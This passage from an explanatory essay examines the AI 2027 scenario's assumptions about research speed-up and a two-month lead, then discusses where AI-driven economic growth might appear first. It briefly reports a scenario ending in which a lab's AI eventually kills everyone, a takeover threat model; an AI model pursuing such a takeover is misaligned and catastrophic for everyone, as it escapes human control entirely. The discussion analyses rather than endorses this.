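OpenBrain's two-month lead matters because its research is moving so fast by September 2027. It is then running 300,000 copies of a model that is better at AI research than any person and thinks 50 times as fast, which is equivalent to the labour of 15 million researchers. Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume that progress speeds up only about 50-fold, because the copies still need compute for their experiments. At that rate, OpenBrain makes roughly a year of ordinary progress in AI methods every week, so its two-month lead equals more than eight years of ordinary progress.

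The takeoff happens in a single country because of this assumed 50-fold speed-up on a nearly fixed stock of chips. If the speed-up were only fivefold, a two-month lead would amount to ten months of progress at the normal pace. OpenBrain would then need several more rounds of new chips to get far ahead, and Taiwan, the Netherlands and China's factories would all have time to affect the result. At the 1.9-fold speed-up METR found at Anthropic, the same lead would amount to less than four months.

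Secrecy matters as well. OpenBrain tightens its security after the theft. A second successful theft in September would have given DeepCent the better model immediately, although DeepCent would still have had fewer chips to run it on.

The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the US government slows the project down and transfers other American companies' compute to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. In both endings, robots then expand industry very quickly and China takes part, so the physical stage involves more than one country even though the scenario begins inside one American company.

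Kokotajlo, who had come to think 2027 was too early, now writes that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The magazine says that many of the premises behind such warnings are still hotly contested, and that even most people who share the worry expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

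### Where growth would appear first

The place that builds advanced AI may not be the first to grow faster because of it. Today people use AI most where incomes are high. In a September 2025 report, Anthropic compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its population share and India's was 0.27 times, so use per working-age person was about 17 times as high in Singapore, which has no frontier laboratory. Across countries, 1% more income per person went with about 0.7% more use per person.

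The index covers only Anthropic's products, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. It also measures use rather than growth. A clinic in India that previously had no doctor could gain more from AI than a bank in Singapore that used it much more, but only to write slightly better reports.

Each loop would also produce growth in different places. During a software takeoff, a company might keep its best models for its own research, so that even its home country saw little extra growth until afterwards. The chip-production loop would produce growth where people built the factories and power stations. Hanson's economy of software workers could grow anywhere with the machines to run them.

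Before any takeoff, the clearest boom has been in the AI supply chain. Taiwan's economy grew more than 7% in 2025, largely because of AI hardware exports, while the American economy grew about 2%.
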